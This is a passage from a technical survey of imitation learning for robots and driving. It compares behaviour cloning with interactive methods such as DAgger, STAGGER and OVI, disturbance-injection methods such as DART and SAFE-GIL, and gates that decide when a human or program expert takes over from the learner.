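1. The current policy completes a run, and the algorithm picks one of the visited states at random.
2. The expert labels that state.
3. The learner updates its policy at once and starts another run.

After N labels, the learner has N policies, and the final policy picks one of them at random for each new run. Its loss is at most about

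$$\mu H\cdot\frac{\ln|\Pi|}{N}$$

DAgger's guarantee has the same form, with N as the number of runs, but DAgger needs H labels per run. Li and Zhang explain that labelling a whole run delays feedback the learner could have used sooner.

The money spent on N interactive labels would buy CN ordinary labels, or CN/H demonstrations, and cloning's loss limit would then be RH·ln|Π|/(CN). STAGGER has the better guarantee when C is less than R/μ. With R = 1,000 and μ = 5, this holds as long as an interactive label costs less than 200 times as much as an ordinary one. In the running example, 100,000 interactive labels would limit the loss to 0.5 points. The same number of ordinary labels makes 100 demonstrations, which would limit it to 100 points. Cloning would need 20,000 demonstrations to reach 0.5.

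This is consistent with the lower bound, because STAGGER still needs 100,000 runs and only needs fewer expert labels in each. Li and Zhang treat those runs as free, which is reasonable in a simulator, but on a road every run puts a partly trained policy in control of a car. The advantage also disappears where a mistake is irreversible, because μ is then close to R and the permitted price ratio falls to about 1.

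Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with runs of 1,000 steps. With half as many labels, STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several of them, although the gains were smaller for the Ant and Hopper robots. An interactive label was therefore worth about two ordinary ones, or about three for the walking robot, far fewer than the 200 in the worked example. This gap is not surprising, because both guarantees are for worst cases and cloning does much better than its worst case on these tasks.

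Interactive labels had a larger advantage on a harder task. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), a robot learned to retrieve objects from clutter by copying a teacher policy. Cloning from 26,373 labels succeeded in 66.7% of attempts. Using the same number of labels on states the learner had reached raised this to 87.8%. Cloning from 111,555 ordinary labels, more than four times as many, achieved only 78.8%, so the advantage came from which states were labeled.

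### Combining recordings with corrections

Many projects have recordings before they can get an expert's time for corrections. Li and Zhang's hybrid method, WARM-STAGGER, discards every policy that disagrees with a recorded demonstration and then runs STAGGER on the rest. They prove that it does not do much worse than using either source of data alone, and they construct a task in which it does far better than both.

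In one example, a car drives along a cliff road, where any wrong action sends it over the edge and it stays there for the rest of the run. Even when the expert is driving, the car occasionally drifts onto a safe slope. The right action there returns it to the road, while a wrong one takes it to a rest area, where it stays until the driver finds the way out.

Cloning never learns the way out of the rest area, because the expert makes no mistakes on the slope and so never ends up there. So it must learn the right action for almost every part of the slope. STAGGER could learn the way out from a single label, but its early policies drive off the cliff before covering much of the road. WARM-STAGGER learns the road from demonstrations, reaches the rest area by making a mistake on the slope, and then gets the label that shows the way out.

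Li and Zhang simulated a version with 200 road states, 1,000 slope states and runs of 100 steps. Starting with 800 recorded state-action pairs, the hybrid learned much faster than either other method for the same total cost. With only 200 pairs, it still had to explore the cliff road before it could benefit from the slope. On the four MuJoCo robots, the hybrid did about as well as STAGGER when the two kinds of label cost the same. When interactive labels cost twice as much, it did better than both other methods if a suitable share of the budget went on recordings.

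In the cliff example, the learner gets demonstrations where a mistake is final and corrections where it can recover. The same split would suit the lane-keeping car, with demonstrations beside the ditch and corrections beside the grass verge.

### When the learner cannot represent the expert

Much of the theory assumes realizability, which *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls impractical. Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes based on realizability and the expert's coverage.

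In the *easy* regime, the learner can represent the expert, and they advise collecting as much data as possible and using a flexible model. In the *hard* regime, described earlier, an imperfect learner reaches states the expert never visits. The *Goldilocks* regime lies between these, with the expert visiting every state at least occasionally.

Their correction for the Goldilocks regime is a family of methods called ALICE, which use a simulator. One version runs the learner to see which states it visits, then gives more weight to the expert's recordings of those states. If a state makes up 1 in 10,000 of the expert's steps and 1 in 100 of the learner's, its recordings get a weight of 100. Weighting can't help if the expert never visited the state. Errors in estimating the weights also add to the loss, and they are likely to be largest for states with few recordings. Cloning did so well on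 the standard benchmarks that ALICE had little room to show a benefit.

How many points an imperfect learner loses also depends on how we measure its imperfection. If the best available policy errs on a share ε of the expert's steps, cloning by counting errors can lose RHε points, which again includes the factor of H. Cloning with the logarithmic loss avoids that factor under a stricter measure of imperfection, which becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any run the expert might produce.

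Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, found that the logarithmic loss can fail badly without that stricter condition. Suppose each run has 1,000 steps and the best policy on the list has a squared Hellinger distance of 0.001 from the expert's runs, on a scale from 0 to 2. Cloning can still choose a policy whose squared distance is on the order of 1.

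Interaction alone does not remove this problem. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each step can lose a factor on the order of H, including the objectives that interactive methods use. Another estimator can in principle avoid this growth with H using the same data, but it is computationally impractical. For one simple family of models, they show that avoiding most of the growth is computationally hard under a standard cryptographic assumption.

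### Learning what actions are worth

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, avoid the difficulty by requiring the learner to represent only how good each action is if the expert acts afterwards. This can be much simpler than representing which action the expert takes. For example, a driver might choose between two equally fast lanes based on a detail of the scene that doesn't affect the journey. A network must be able to detect that detail to copy the choice, whereas a value function only needs to score the two lanes equally.

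Their algorithm, OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation Learning), assumes that the expert's value function is on a list of candidates. The learner never sees any rewards. OVI works through the task one step at a time, and at step h it proceeds as follows:

1. The policy learned so far drives up to step h, and the expert labels the states it reaches there.
2. The algorithm searches the list for the value function under which the expert's actions beat the learner's by the largest margin.
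3. The learner raises the probability of the actions that this function scores highly.
4. After many repetitions of steps 2 and 3, the learner averages the resulting policies and moves on to step h + 1.

If no function on the list assigns much higher value to the expert's actions than to the learner's, then the true one doesn't either, and the learner's return must be close to the expert's. However, with R fixed, the number of expert labels required for this guarantee grows with the fifth power of the horizon, so for long runs it is more a proof that learning is possible than a practical guide to how many labels to collect.

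Recordings alone cannot replace the expert's answers here. Suppose left and right are equally good turns and the expert always turns left. A learner that chooses actions only by their value will turn right half the time. Further along the right-hand road, it reaches a choice where the candidate value functions rank the actions differently. Because the expert never takes that road, no number of recordings would show which ranking is correct, but the expert could settle the question immediately if asked there.

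Viano and colleagues prove that learners of this kind can lose at least a quarter of a point in a two-step task, however many demonstrations they have. Other offline methods can succeed, but in the worst case the number of demonstrations they need grows with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's possible policies. Good coverage by the expert would remove the obstacle, as in the Goldilocks regime, but Viano and colleagues do not consider this condition easy to meet.

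They tested the idea by shrinking the learner's network. In four simple control tasks, the expert's network had two layers of 64 units each, and the learners' layers had between 2 and 64. Each offline method received 10 expert demonstrations and each interactive method had 10 rounds of labelling, with 50 repetitions. With 64 units per layer, cloning and DAgger both did well, but they got worse as the network shrank. OVI did best at every size and still performed well with 2 units per layer.

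DAgger's decline shows that expert access alone was not enough. An offline value-based method also generally deteriorated faster than OVI. The experiments used a simplified OVI with a single policy for all steps, so they don't test the theorem directly.

OVI can match the expert's return without matching its behaviour. In a synthetic task, its return approached the expert's, but its runs stayed just as different from the expert's. This difference is harmless if the return measures everything that matters. If the return omits a kind of harm that the expert happens to avoid, a learner that matches only the return might not avoid it.

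### When the expert makes mistakes

Adam Block, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, also co-wrote a reply to it, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The reply keeps the realizability assumption, but at each step, with probability η, a random action replaces the expert's correct one. The learner has to match how the expert would perform without this noise.

In the worst case, the number of recordings this requires grows exponentially with the horizon, by a factor of about (1 − η)<sup>−H</sup>. With one error per hundred steps and runs of 1,000 steps, that factor is about 23,000, because a recorded error changes what happens next and only about one recording in 23,000 stays on the error-free path to the end. An interactive learner can follow that path itself and ask for a label at each state. Most of the labels will be right, and the number of runs the learner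 needs grows only polynomially with the horizon.

Sriraman and colleagues trained small language models to add 31 numbers and report the remainder after division by 7, writing out each intermediate result. When the teacher made no mistakes, cloning learned fastest. When the teacher had a 20% chance at each token of going wrong and writing randomly from then on, cloning learned nothing from over a million expert interactions. Standard on-policy distillation also failed, but it reached perfect accuracy when modified so that the student always wrote its most probable token, which kept the student on the error-free path more often.

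On school mathematics problems, every interactive method clearly beat cloning, even with the teacher at its normal setting. The student had 270 million parameters and the teacher had a billion, so this may reflect the student's limits more than the teacher's mistakes. Labeling errors also aren't always random. A driver who always reacts a quarter of a second late makes the same kind of error each time, so asking more often won't average it out.

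### How far the results agree

The theorems are compatible because they change different assumptions.

| Source | Can the learner represent the expert's policy? | Are the labels reliable? | What counts as the cost? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* | Yes | Yes | Runs | Interaction cannot improve on cloning in general |
| Li and Zhang | Yes | Yes | Labelled states | Interaction has the better guarantee if C < R/μ |
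| Viano and colleagues | Not required, but it must represent the expert's values | Yes | Expert labels | Interaction is necessary in general |
| Sriraman and colleagues | Yes | No | Runs | Interaction can reduce the data needed exponentially |

The case for ordinary demonstrations is strongest when the expert is a program that provides clean labels, and the learner has the same information and a network at least as large as the expert's. A human driver teaching a camera-based network does not reliably meet either condition. Most of this theory also assumes a list of separate actions, but steering is continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives lower bounds showing that such guarantees can fail for continuous actions.

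Even when all the assumptions hold, a learner can need a very large number of demonstrations if a single departure from the expert's path might kill someone. The bound limits the share of runs with a departure to about ln|Π|/n for n demonstrations. With ln|Π| = 10, limiting departures to one run in a million would take about ten million demonstrations. For a danger like the fog, which is equally rare whoever drives, recording more of the expert's drives in fog would reduce that number, but correcting the learner would not.

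## The case for steering the expert towards danger during demonstrations

With DAgger, a half-trained policy has to drive towards a ditch before the expert can label what to do there. *Disturbance injection* instead records recoveries during the demonstration, by adding errors to the executed actions that the expert then has to correct. The learner trains on these demonstrations by ordinary behaviour cloning and doesn't act until training is over.

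### Early methods

The idea is nearly as old as neural-network driving. ALVINN was a small network that learned to steer a converted van by watching a human driver. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau used software to create the examples of recovery missing from the driver's demonstrations. The program made 14 copies of each camera image, shifted by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees, to show the road as seen from a van out of position. For each copy, it calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver was heading for. After about five minutes of training, the network could drive at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

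In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) altered the recorded path instead of the image. They had about 60 days of recorded driving, yet a network trained by plain imitation still got stuck behind parked cars or hit them. So they moved the midpoint of some recorded paths by up to half a metre along each axis, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve back to the original route. Some altered paths ran into other cars or off the road, and extra training penalties taught the network to avoid both.

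In simulation, each network started out of position before a bend, in 20 variations of the scenario. The network trained by plain imitation recovered in none of them, every network trained on altered paths recovered in at least half, and the best recovered in all. On ordinary recordings, however, plain imitation had a smaller error than the full version, even though the full version drove far better.

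Both methods keep people out of danger, because the mistakes exist only in the data. But the recovery comes from a formula, which can calculate the way back to the middle of an empty lane but may not give the action a driver would choose with a lorry alongside. Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, use a similar idea for robot arms. They alter the arm's recorded position and require only the later part of the planned movement to match the demonstration, which leaves the network free to choose the way back. This made three kinds of policy more robust across 51 simulated tasks.

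*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the expert's commands so that the expert demonstrates how to recover from errors. It first trains a policy on one batch of demonstrations and measures how the policy's actions differ from the expert's. The noise added in the next batch has the same pattern as those differences, scaled to the error expected at the end of training. If the learner's sideways movements are less accurate than its forward ones, the noise is mostly sideways.

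Four people used DART to train a robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. The robot succeeded in 79% of attempts, compared with 49% for cloning with the same number of demonstrations. With more noise, the success rate was only 72%, perhaps because people found it hard to compensate. In a separate test with a simulated humanoid, the noise lowered the expert's reward during data collection by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran during training earned over 80% less than the expert. An expert who stays in control can therefore show small recoveries without the large failures of an early policy.

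Recent theoretical work cited in *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) shows that random noise can limit the growth of errors in continuous control. But random pushes rarely take a car far in one direction. If each of 20 equal pushes goes left or right at random, their combined effect is typically that of four or five pushes in one direction, whereas 20 pushes towards a ditch add up in full.

### How close failure is

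*SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) calculates which push leads most directly to failure. The engineer first defines the *failure set*, which contains every state that counts as a failure, such as a position inside an obstacle or off a runway. A function l(x) describes this set by being positive outside it and zero or negative inside it. This function can be the distance to the nearest obstacle.

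Distance alone is a poor measure of danger. A robot half a metre from a wall is safe if it is driving alongside the wall, but not if it is driving straight at it and cannot turn in time. *Reachability analysis* takes this into account by calculating how close the robot will come to the failure set in the future. It treats the problem as a contest between the robot's control u, which steers away from failure, and a disturbance d, which steers towards it and has a maximum size d̄. The *reachability value function* is the closest approach when both do as well as they can:

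$$V(x)=\max_{u}\,\min_{d}\,\min_{t}\; l(x_t)$$

Unlike the value function defined earlier, which is an average return, V is a safety margin. A computer can find it by working backwards. At the final step, V equals l. At each earlier step, V is the smaller of the present margin and the best margin that the control can secure from the next state x′ against the worst disturbance:

$$V_t(x)=\min\Big\{\,l(x),\;\max_{u}\min_{d}V_{t+1}(x')\Big\}$$

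The calculation stops when further steps no longer change the values.

Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second, can turn at up to 1 radian per second, and is heading straight at a long wall 3 metres away. Its tightest turn has a radius of 1 metre, so without a disturbance it can stay at least 2 metres from the wall, and V is 2. A disturbance that cancels 0.6 radians per second of turning leaves 0.4. The tightest turn then has a radius of 2.5 metres, and V falls to 0.5. If the robot instead starts 2 metres from the wall, V is −0.5 and the worst disturbance will make it crash.

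The states where V is zero or negative form the *unrecoverable set*, which control engineers call the backward reachable tube. From these states, the worst disturbance leads to failure whatever control is applied. The set depends on the size of the disturbance. At 2 metres from the wall, the robot can still escape if the disturbance weakens or stops, but at less than 1 metre it will crash even without a disturbance.

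The calculation of V assumes the best possible control, while recoverability (μ) measures how much worse a mistake makes the outcome if the actual expert then takes over. A robot 1.1 metres from the wall can escape if it immediately turns as sharply as possible, but a human operator with a normal reaction time will probably hit the wall. The expert may therefore be unable to recover from more states than V indicates.

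### What SAFE-GIL executes and what it records

At each state, SAFE-GIL chooses the disturbance that lowers V fastest:

$$d^*(x)=\underset{|d|\le\bar d}{\arg\min}\;\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,u,d)$$

Here f is the *dynamics model*, which gives the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V is the direction in which V rises fastest. For the wheeled robot, d\* is a turn at the maximum allowed strength towards the more dangerous side. Data collection then works as follows:

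1. The robot starts from a random state and the expert begins the task.
2. At each step, the algorithm picks a limit d̄ at random between 0 and a fixed maximum, and looks up the worst disturbance of that size.
3. The robot executes the expert's action plus the disturbance.
4. The algorithm records the state together with the expert's intended action, without the disturbance.
5. After the chosen number of demonstrations, the engineer trains a policy on the recorded pairs by behaviour cloning.

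The difference between steps 3 and 4 is essential. Suppose an obstacle is on the right, the expert turns left at 0.1 radians per second, and the disturbance adds a right turn of 0.3. The robot turns right at 0.2, but the algorithm records a left turn of 0.1. At the next time step, the robot points more towards the obstacle, so the expert turns left harder, and the algorithm records an example of recovery. If it recorded the executed actions instead, it would teach the learner to turn towards obstacles.

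Disturbance injection and DAgger both execute one action and record another, but with disturbance injection the expert's command still moves the vehicle, so a human driver can see the response and adjust. This removes part of Spencer and colleagues' objection to DAgger's labels.

The limit on the disturbance varies from step to step because a disturbance at full strength throughout would bring the robot too close to failure, and because nobody knows in advance how large the learner's errors will be.

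### Navigation, taxiing and flight

In the first experiment, a planning program was the expert for a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Ciftci and colleagues trained 10 networks for each setting and tested them from 100 random starting positions. In the second experiment, a simulated aircraft had to taxi along a runway 20 metres wide. The expert program received the aircraft's exact position, whereas the learner received only images from a camera on the wing.

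The limits in this table are shares of the maximum steering command. The cost covers only the runs that stayed safe. For the robot, it combines distance from the goal, contact with obstacles and control effort. For the aircraft, it is the mean squared distance from the centre line.

| Task | Maximum disturbance | Share of runs that failed | Cost of safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.2 | 0.19 | 2,975 |
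| Navigation | 0.4 | 0.11 | 3,089 |
| Navigation | 0.6 | 0.07 | 3,156 |
| Taxiing | 0.1 | 0.66 | 9.5 |
| Taxiing | 0.3 | 0.63 | 12.6 |
| Taxiing | 0.5 | 0.11 | 14.1 |

In navigation, tripling the limit cut collisions by almost two thirds and raised the average cost of safe runs by 6%. Ciftci and colleagues expected some loss of performance, because time spent near obstacles leaves fewer examples of efficient driving. Part of the increase may also come from averaging only the safe runs, since a safer policy completes some difficult runs that would otherwise have ended in a collision and been excluded.

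Gaussian noise, uniform noise and DART did not improve safety in the navigation task. DART copies the size and pattern of the learner's errors but gives no extra weight to errors that lead to a collision. Plain cloning improved only slowly with more demonstrations because the expert still never visited some dangerous states. Adding SAFE-GIL's disturbance to the expert's runs within DAgger gave fewer collisions than DAgger alone and more efficient runs than SAFE-GIL alone.

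In the taxiing results, raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.3 made the aircraft less accurate but hardly any safer. Most of the safety benefit came between 0.3 and 0.5, and even at 0.5 the aircraft left the runway in about one run in nine.

Ciftci and colleagues also tested a *safety filter*, a program that overrides the learner when it nears the unrecoverable set. With the aircraft's exact position, the filter kept a cloned policy on the runway, but the policy had not learned to return to the centre line. When the filter had to estimate the position from camera images, it did little better than cloning alone, even after training on 10,000 extra images. SAFE-GIL needs the exact position only while collecting demonstrations. Adding a filter after SAFE-GIL training reduced failures further.

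The third experiment used a real quadrotor drone. A person flew the demonstrations with a game controller while the program disturbed the commands. Each policy then made five flights in each of four obstacle layouts, two of which were new. The cloned policy collided in 11 of its 20 flights, with rates from 20% to 80% depending on the layout. SAFE-GIL had no collisions. Twenty flights are enough to show a large improvement but not a very low risk, because a policy that crashes in 14% of flights would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 in a row.

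The calculation for the quadrotor assumed that it tilts as soon as it receives a command. The real one responds with a delay, so a safety filter based on the same model still allowed collisions in 40% of flights in one layout. The approximate model was good enough for choosing disturbances. A poorly chosen disturbance makes a demonstration less useful, but a late override by the filter can cause a crash.

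### Replacing the value function with simulation

The standard way to compute V uses a grid of states. With 101 points per variable, the grid has about a million points for the wheeled robot's three variables and would have about a trillion for six. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) avoids the grid by using *model predictive control* (MPC), which simulates possible futures from the current state to choose the next action.

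They first turn the contest between control and disturbance into a simpler problem. The worst disturbance always opposes the best escape. A control of up to ū and a disturbance of up to d̄ therefore act together like a single, weaker control of up to ū − d̄. The wall example used the same subtraction, 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The program only has to find the best escape for a robot with weaker controls and then push the other way:

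1. From the current state, it generates 500 to 1,000 random sequences of actions within the weaker limit.
2. It simulates each sequence between one and four seconds ahead and notes how close the robot comes to the failure set.
3. It averages the sequences that keep the robot farthest away, which gives an estimate of the best escape.
4. It takes the first action of that escape and applies a disturbance of size d̄ in the opposite direction.

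This needs a simulator but no equations of motion. The proof assumes the controls enter the equations linearly, so the disturbance is an approximation for other systems.

Qiu and colleagues compared the result with the grid calculation in 100,000 states, for a wheeled robot with a disturbance of 0.5 radians per second. They found a mean squared error of 0.19, which they describe as low. Both methods push at full strength to one side or the other, so if the error was calculated from disturbances in radians per second, they disagreed on the direction in about a fifth of the states. The later experiments suggest that this was accurate enough to be useful.

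In simulation, a four-legged robot had to walk between obstacles in a layout it had not trained on. Its collision rate fell from 0.37 to 0.34 to 0.19 as the limit rose from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7 of the maximum command. Random noise did not help, but DART helped somewhat, which it had not done in the earlier navigation task. The robot also reached the goal more often than with plain cloning, and Qiu and colleagues conclude that their method resolves the conflict between safety and performance. However, a run counted as successful only if the robot avoided a collision, so the success rate does not show whether the safe runs became slower or less direct.

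They also tested the methods on a simulated racing car, where random noise did help. On a new track, the car travelled an average of 68 metres with the calculated disturbance, 49 with Gaussian noise, 43 with uniform noise and 26 with plain cloning. On the training track, DAgger did worse than cloning because the expert was a simple program that steered towards the nearest point on a planned route. Its steering commands were good near that route but too aggressive in the unusual positions the learner reached. Disturbance injection depends less on commands from such positions because the expert is still driving and usually stays closer to its route.

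Qiu and colleagues collected all the demonstrations for a real quadrotor in simulation. The policy trained on the disturbed expert's demonstrations stayed safe in 73% of simulated tests and 9 of 12 real flights, compared with 41% and 3 of 12 for the cloned policy. The cloned policy often backed away from an obstacle correctly but then kept flying backwards even when there was a clear way forward. Its training data contained few examples of backward flight, whereas the disturbed expert had often needed to retreat and start again.

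### Disturbances without a failure set

A simulator removes the need for equations, but the engineer still has to define failure. An engineer can define "off the runway" in one line of code, but a failure set for city driving would have to cover pedestrians, cyclists and other cars, all of which move. Ciftci and colleagues suggest learning the safety limits from data, but they have not tested this.

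*Robotic Data Inoculation* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs neither a dynamics model nor a failure set. A person controls a robot arm while a neural network adds small changes to the commands. The network is trained by reinforcement learning to help, using a signal that indicates whether the task has succeeded. Early in training, its poor estimates push the arm into awkward positions. Later, its deviations should resemble those of a policy trained on the same data. The person corrects for the network's changes throughout.

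The table gives the success rates of cloned policies trained on the three kinds of demonstration that Li and colleagues collected.

| Task | No disturbance | Random noise | Learned disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a cable through a port | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Balancing two cubes on a third | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Removing a key from a keyboard | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The differences in the keyboard task are small compared with the variation between trials. In the cube task, most corrections under the learned disturbance came while the arm was placing and releasing the cubes, when nearly all failures happen. With random noise, many came after the release, when the arm only had to move away. The learned disturbance therefore led people to demonstrate recovery mainly in the critical states, although nobody had marked those states in advance. But these states are not safety-critical,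 and a signal for task success does not distinguish a dropped cube from an injury unless the engineer designs it to.

A person can also provide the disturbance. In *Adversarial Data Collection* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a second operator moved or turned an object just as the robot was about to grasp it, and sometimes changed the instruction partway through. Recording an episode took 40 seconds instead of 25. At the most difficult table height, the trained robot succeeded in 72% of attempts, compared with 13% for one trained on a similar amount of ordinary data. This comparison overstates the effect of the disturbances, because only the new demonstrations varied the table height.

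Moving the object creates situations that errors in the robot's own actions would not. SAFE-GIL can push a car towards a pedestrian already in the road, but it cannot make a pedestrian step into the road. Dangers that arise no matter who is driving, like the fog in the earlier example, must be created or found some other way.

### How hard to push

A stronger disturbance produces more examples of recovery, but it can also push the expert into states where recovery is impossible. Ciftci et al. and Qiu et al. both warn that safety gets worse again once the disturbance passes some limit. Demonstrations from unrecoverable states teach the learner nothing useful, as with the car sliding on ice.

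Human experts become unable to correct disturbances sooner than planning programs do. In early trials, Li and colleagues found that people could not correct a disturbance that changed direction too often, so the researchers held each one constant for half a second. Even so, the operators succeeded less often at the start of data collection, when the second network was still untrained.

Ciftci and colleagues report that a limit of 20% to 30% of the maximum command gave the best balance of safety and performance, but this range doesn't suit every task. In taxiing, the aircraft left the runway in 63% of runs at a limit of 30%, and only the higher limit made it much safer. An engineer may need to try several limits, and each one requires a new set of demonstrations. Ciftci and colleagues propose adjusting the limit during collection to match the learner's measured error, much as DART adjusts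 its noise.

Demonstrations near real hazards can cause harm, because the program deliberately steers towards a crash, even though the expert keeps control. None of these experiments disturbed the controls of a vehicle with people in it. Qiu and colleagues collected their demonstrations in simulation, and the disturbed flights in the SAFE-GIL experiment used a small drone. Ciftci and colleagues suggest running a safety filter during collection to catch failures that the expert can't prevent. On a real car, that filter would need an accurate model and a reliable estimate of the car's position. Filters in their own tests failed for lack of these two things.

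## The case for calling in the expert only at risky moments

The expert stays in control throughout with disturbance injection, and labels every state the learner visits with the original DAgger. Both methods have the expert spend much of their time on situations the learner already handles. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) trained a network to copy a driving program. On about 78% of the training examples, the network's steering was already within 0.05 of the program's, on a scale from −1 to 1. More labels for those states would teach it little, and they note that constant labelling soon exhausts a human driver.

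A *gate* is a rule that decides when the expert takes over. The learner drives until the gate fires, then the expert handles the difficulty, and the learner trains on the expert's actions from those stretches. Because the expert is actually steering, these labels avoid Spencer and colleagues' objection that people give poor labels when the car doesn't respond to them.

### A person as the gate

The simplest gate is the expert's own judgement. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, call this human-gated DAgger:

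1. The engineer trains a first policy by behaviour cloning.
2. The learner drives while the expert watches.
3. When the car leaves the *permitted set*, meaning the states that the expert considers safe, the expert takes the wheel and steers back.
4. The system records the expert's actions during this recovery and nothing else.
5. The expert returns control by pressing a button. After each round, the engineer retrains the policy on all the data so far.

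Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The cloned policy and DAgger's policy each drove about a kilometre and had one collision. The cloned policy left the road six times, and DAgger's policy left it once. HG-DAgger's policy had no collisions and never left the road. A difference of one collision is easy to dismiss as chance, but the drop from six road departures to none is harder to dismiss.

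Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to set a limit for flagging risky states later. The learner was an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained for the same task, whose outputs tend to differ more in unfamiliar states. The researchers call the size of this difference *doubt*, and set the limit at the average doubt at the most recent quarter of the takeovers. In simulation, the finished policy collided 12 times as often per metre when it started from states above the limit as from states below it.

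With a human gate, the expert avoids most of the labelling but still has to watch the learner the whole time. Machine gates are meant to remove the watching too, so they need a signal that a computer can calculate without the expert's input.

### Predicted disagreement

Zhang and Cho's method, SafeDAgger, trains a second network to predict whether the learner's steering would differ too much from the expert's. The expert drives when the prediction is that

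$$\lVert \hat\pi(s)-\pi^*(s)\rVert^2>\tau$$

They set τ to 0.0025, which corresponds to a steering difference of 0.05. The expert labels only the states that the second network flags.

With this gate, even the purely cloned network completed its test laps in a racing simulator without a crash. The expert, a program with access to every car's exact position, drove 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of training, the network no longer needed the gate. DAgger, trained on the same number of examples picked at random from the states its learner had visited, improved more slowly.

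Disagreement with the expert is an imperfect measure of danger. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *ThriftyDAgger* that a robot hand can safely stray far from the expert's path in open space, but hardly at all while grasping something. SafeDAgger's measure also ignored the brake, which may matter more than the steering when the car ahead stops.

### Novelty and the chance of success

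ThriftyDAgger therefore combines two signals. *Novelty* is the variance of an ensemble's proposed actions. *Risk* is one minus an estimate of the learner's chance of completing the task, which a separate network learns from past runs. The expert takes over if either is too high:

$$\text{Novelty}(s)>\delta_h \quad\text{or}\quad \text{Risk}(s,a)>\beta_h$$

The expert hands back control when the learner's action is close to the expert's and the risk is below a second, stricter limit. The gap between the two limits keeps control from switching rapidly back and forth.

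The risk test is meant for critical states that are not rare, like the chess-playing arm's grasp. In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg, and a small error could wedge the ring against the peg. The trained robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts without help, but in only 49 when Hoque and colleagues removed either test.

The engineer sets the limits by choosing a budget. With a budget of 1%, each limit is set so that only 1% of the states visited so far score above it. The budget controls how often the gate calls the expert, but it does not measure how dangerous the top 1% of states are. A poor learner may need help in far more than 1% of states, and a good learner in fewer.

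HG-DAgger's robot succeeded in 57 attempts and SafeDAgger's in 24, but ThriftyDAgger used more human actions than either. Whether it saved effort depends on the cost of switching. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the expert as

$$B=C\,(L+I)$$

where C is the number of interventions per run, L is the time lost in switching control back and forth, and I is the length of an intervention, all in time steps. ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.88 interventions and 43.6 human actions per successful training run, against 1.49 and 20.3 for HG-DAgger. On this formula, ThriftyDAgger is the lighter burden only if each switch costs more than about 38 steps, in runs of at most 175. The formula leaves out the time spent watching, which is HG-DAgger's main cost.

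### A learned stand-in for human judgement

The members of an ensemble can agree on the wrong action. In a driving simulator example from *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), the disagreement signal failed to detect the danger when the car ahead turned suddenly. The same signal also triggered a request for help on a curve that a more practised learner could already handle.

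Their method, AIM, trains a function Q(s, a) to predict whether the expert would intervene. In states where the expert has acted, the target is −1 for the expert's action. It is +1 for the learner's action if the squared difference between the two exceeds a limit ε. A second part of the training passes high scores back to the states that lead up to them, so that the gate can fire before the mistake. The expert takes over when

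$$Q(s,a)>\beta$$

and hands back when the squared difference is ε or less. Here β is the score that 5% of the learner's visited states exceed, so it has the same weakness as ThriftyDAgger's budget.

Cai and colleagues gave every method 2,000 steps of expert attention. AIM's policy then completed 82% of its test drives, compared with 61% for HG-DAgger, 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 33% for cloning. The expert completed 84%. Under a human gate, every step the expert watches counts as attention, so HG-DAgger's learner had driven only 2,000 steps, whereas AIM's had driven about 7,700.

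The expert in these tests was a trained network. In the opening runs, it intervened whenever its action differed enough from the learner's, which is the rule AIM learns to predict. People may intervene for other reasons, and Cai and colleagues did not test the method with human experts.

### Staying where the expert goes

The gates so far depend on estimates that change as the learner trains. Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), in *TubeDAgger*, fix the boundary in advance. From a set of expert runs, a program calculates a region for each moment of the task that should contain the expert's state with a chosen probability. Together these regions form a *reach-tube*. If c<sub>t</sub> is the centre of the tube at time t, r<sub>t</sub> its radius, and A<sub>t</sub> a matrix that adjusts for its shape, the expert takes over when

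$$\lVert A_t(s_t-c_t)\rVert>\beta_+\,r_t$$

and hands back when the distance falls below β<sub>−</sub>r<sub>t</sub>. With limits of 0.8 and 0.5, for example, the expert takes over at 80% of the radius and lets go at half. The learner may choose different actions from the expert as long as they keep it inside the tube.

Lemmel and colleagues compared TubeDAgger with two earlier gates. EnsembleDAgger uses disagreement among networks, and LazyDAgger adds to SafeDAgger separate limits for when the expert takes over and when it hands back control. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, TubeDAgger switched control between learner and expert an average of 84 times before the learner solved the task, compared with 109 for EnsembleDAgger and 536 for LazyDAgger. But its best policy scored about 9,100 on this task, while the other two scored 10,800 and 10,200. On a four-legged robot, TubeDAgger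 also needed fewer switches and scored slightly lower.

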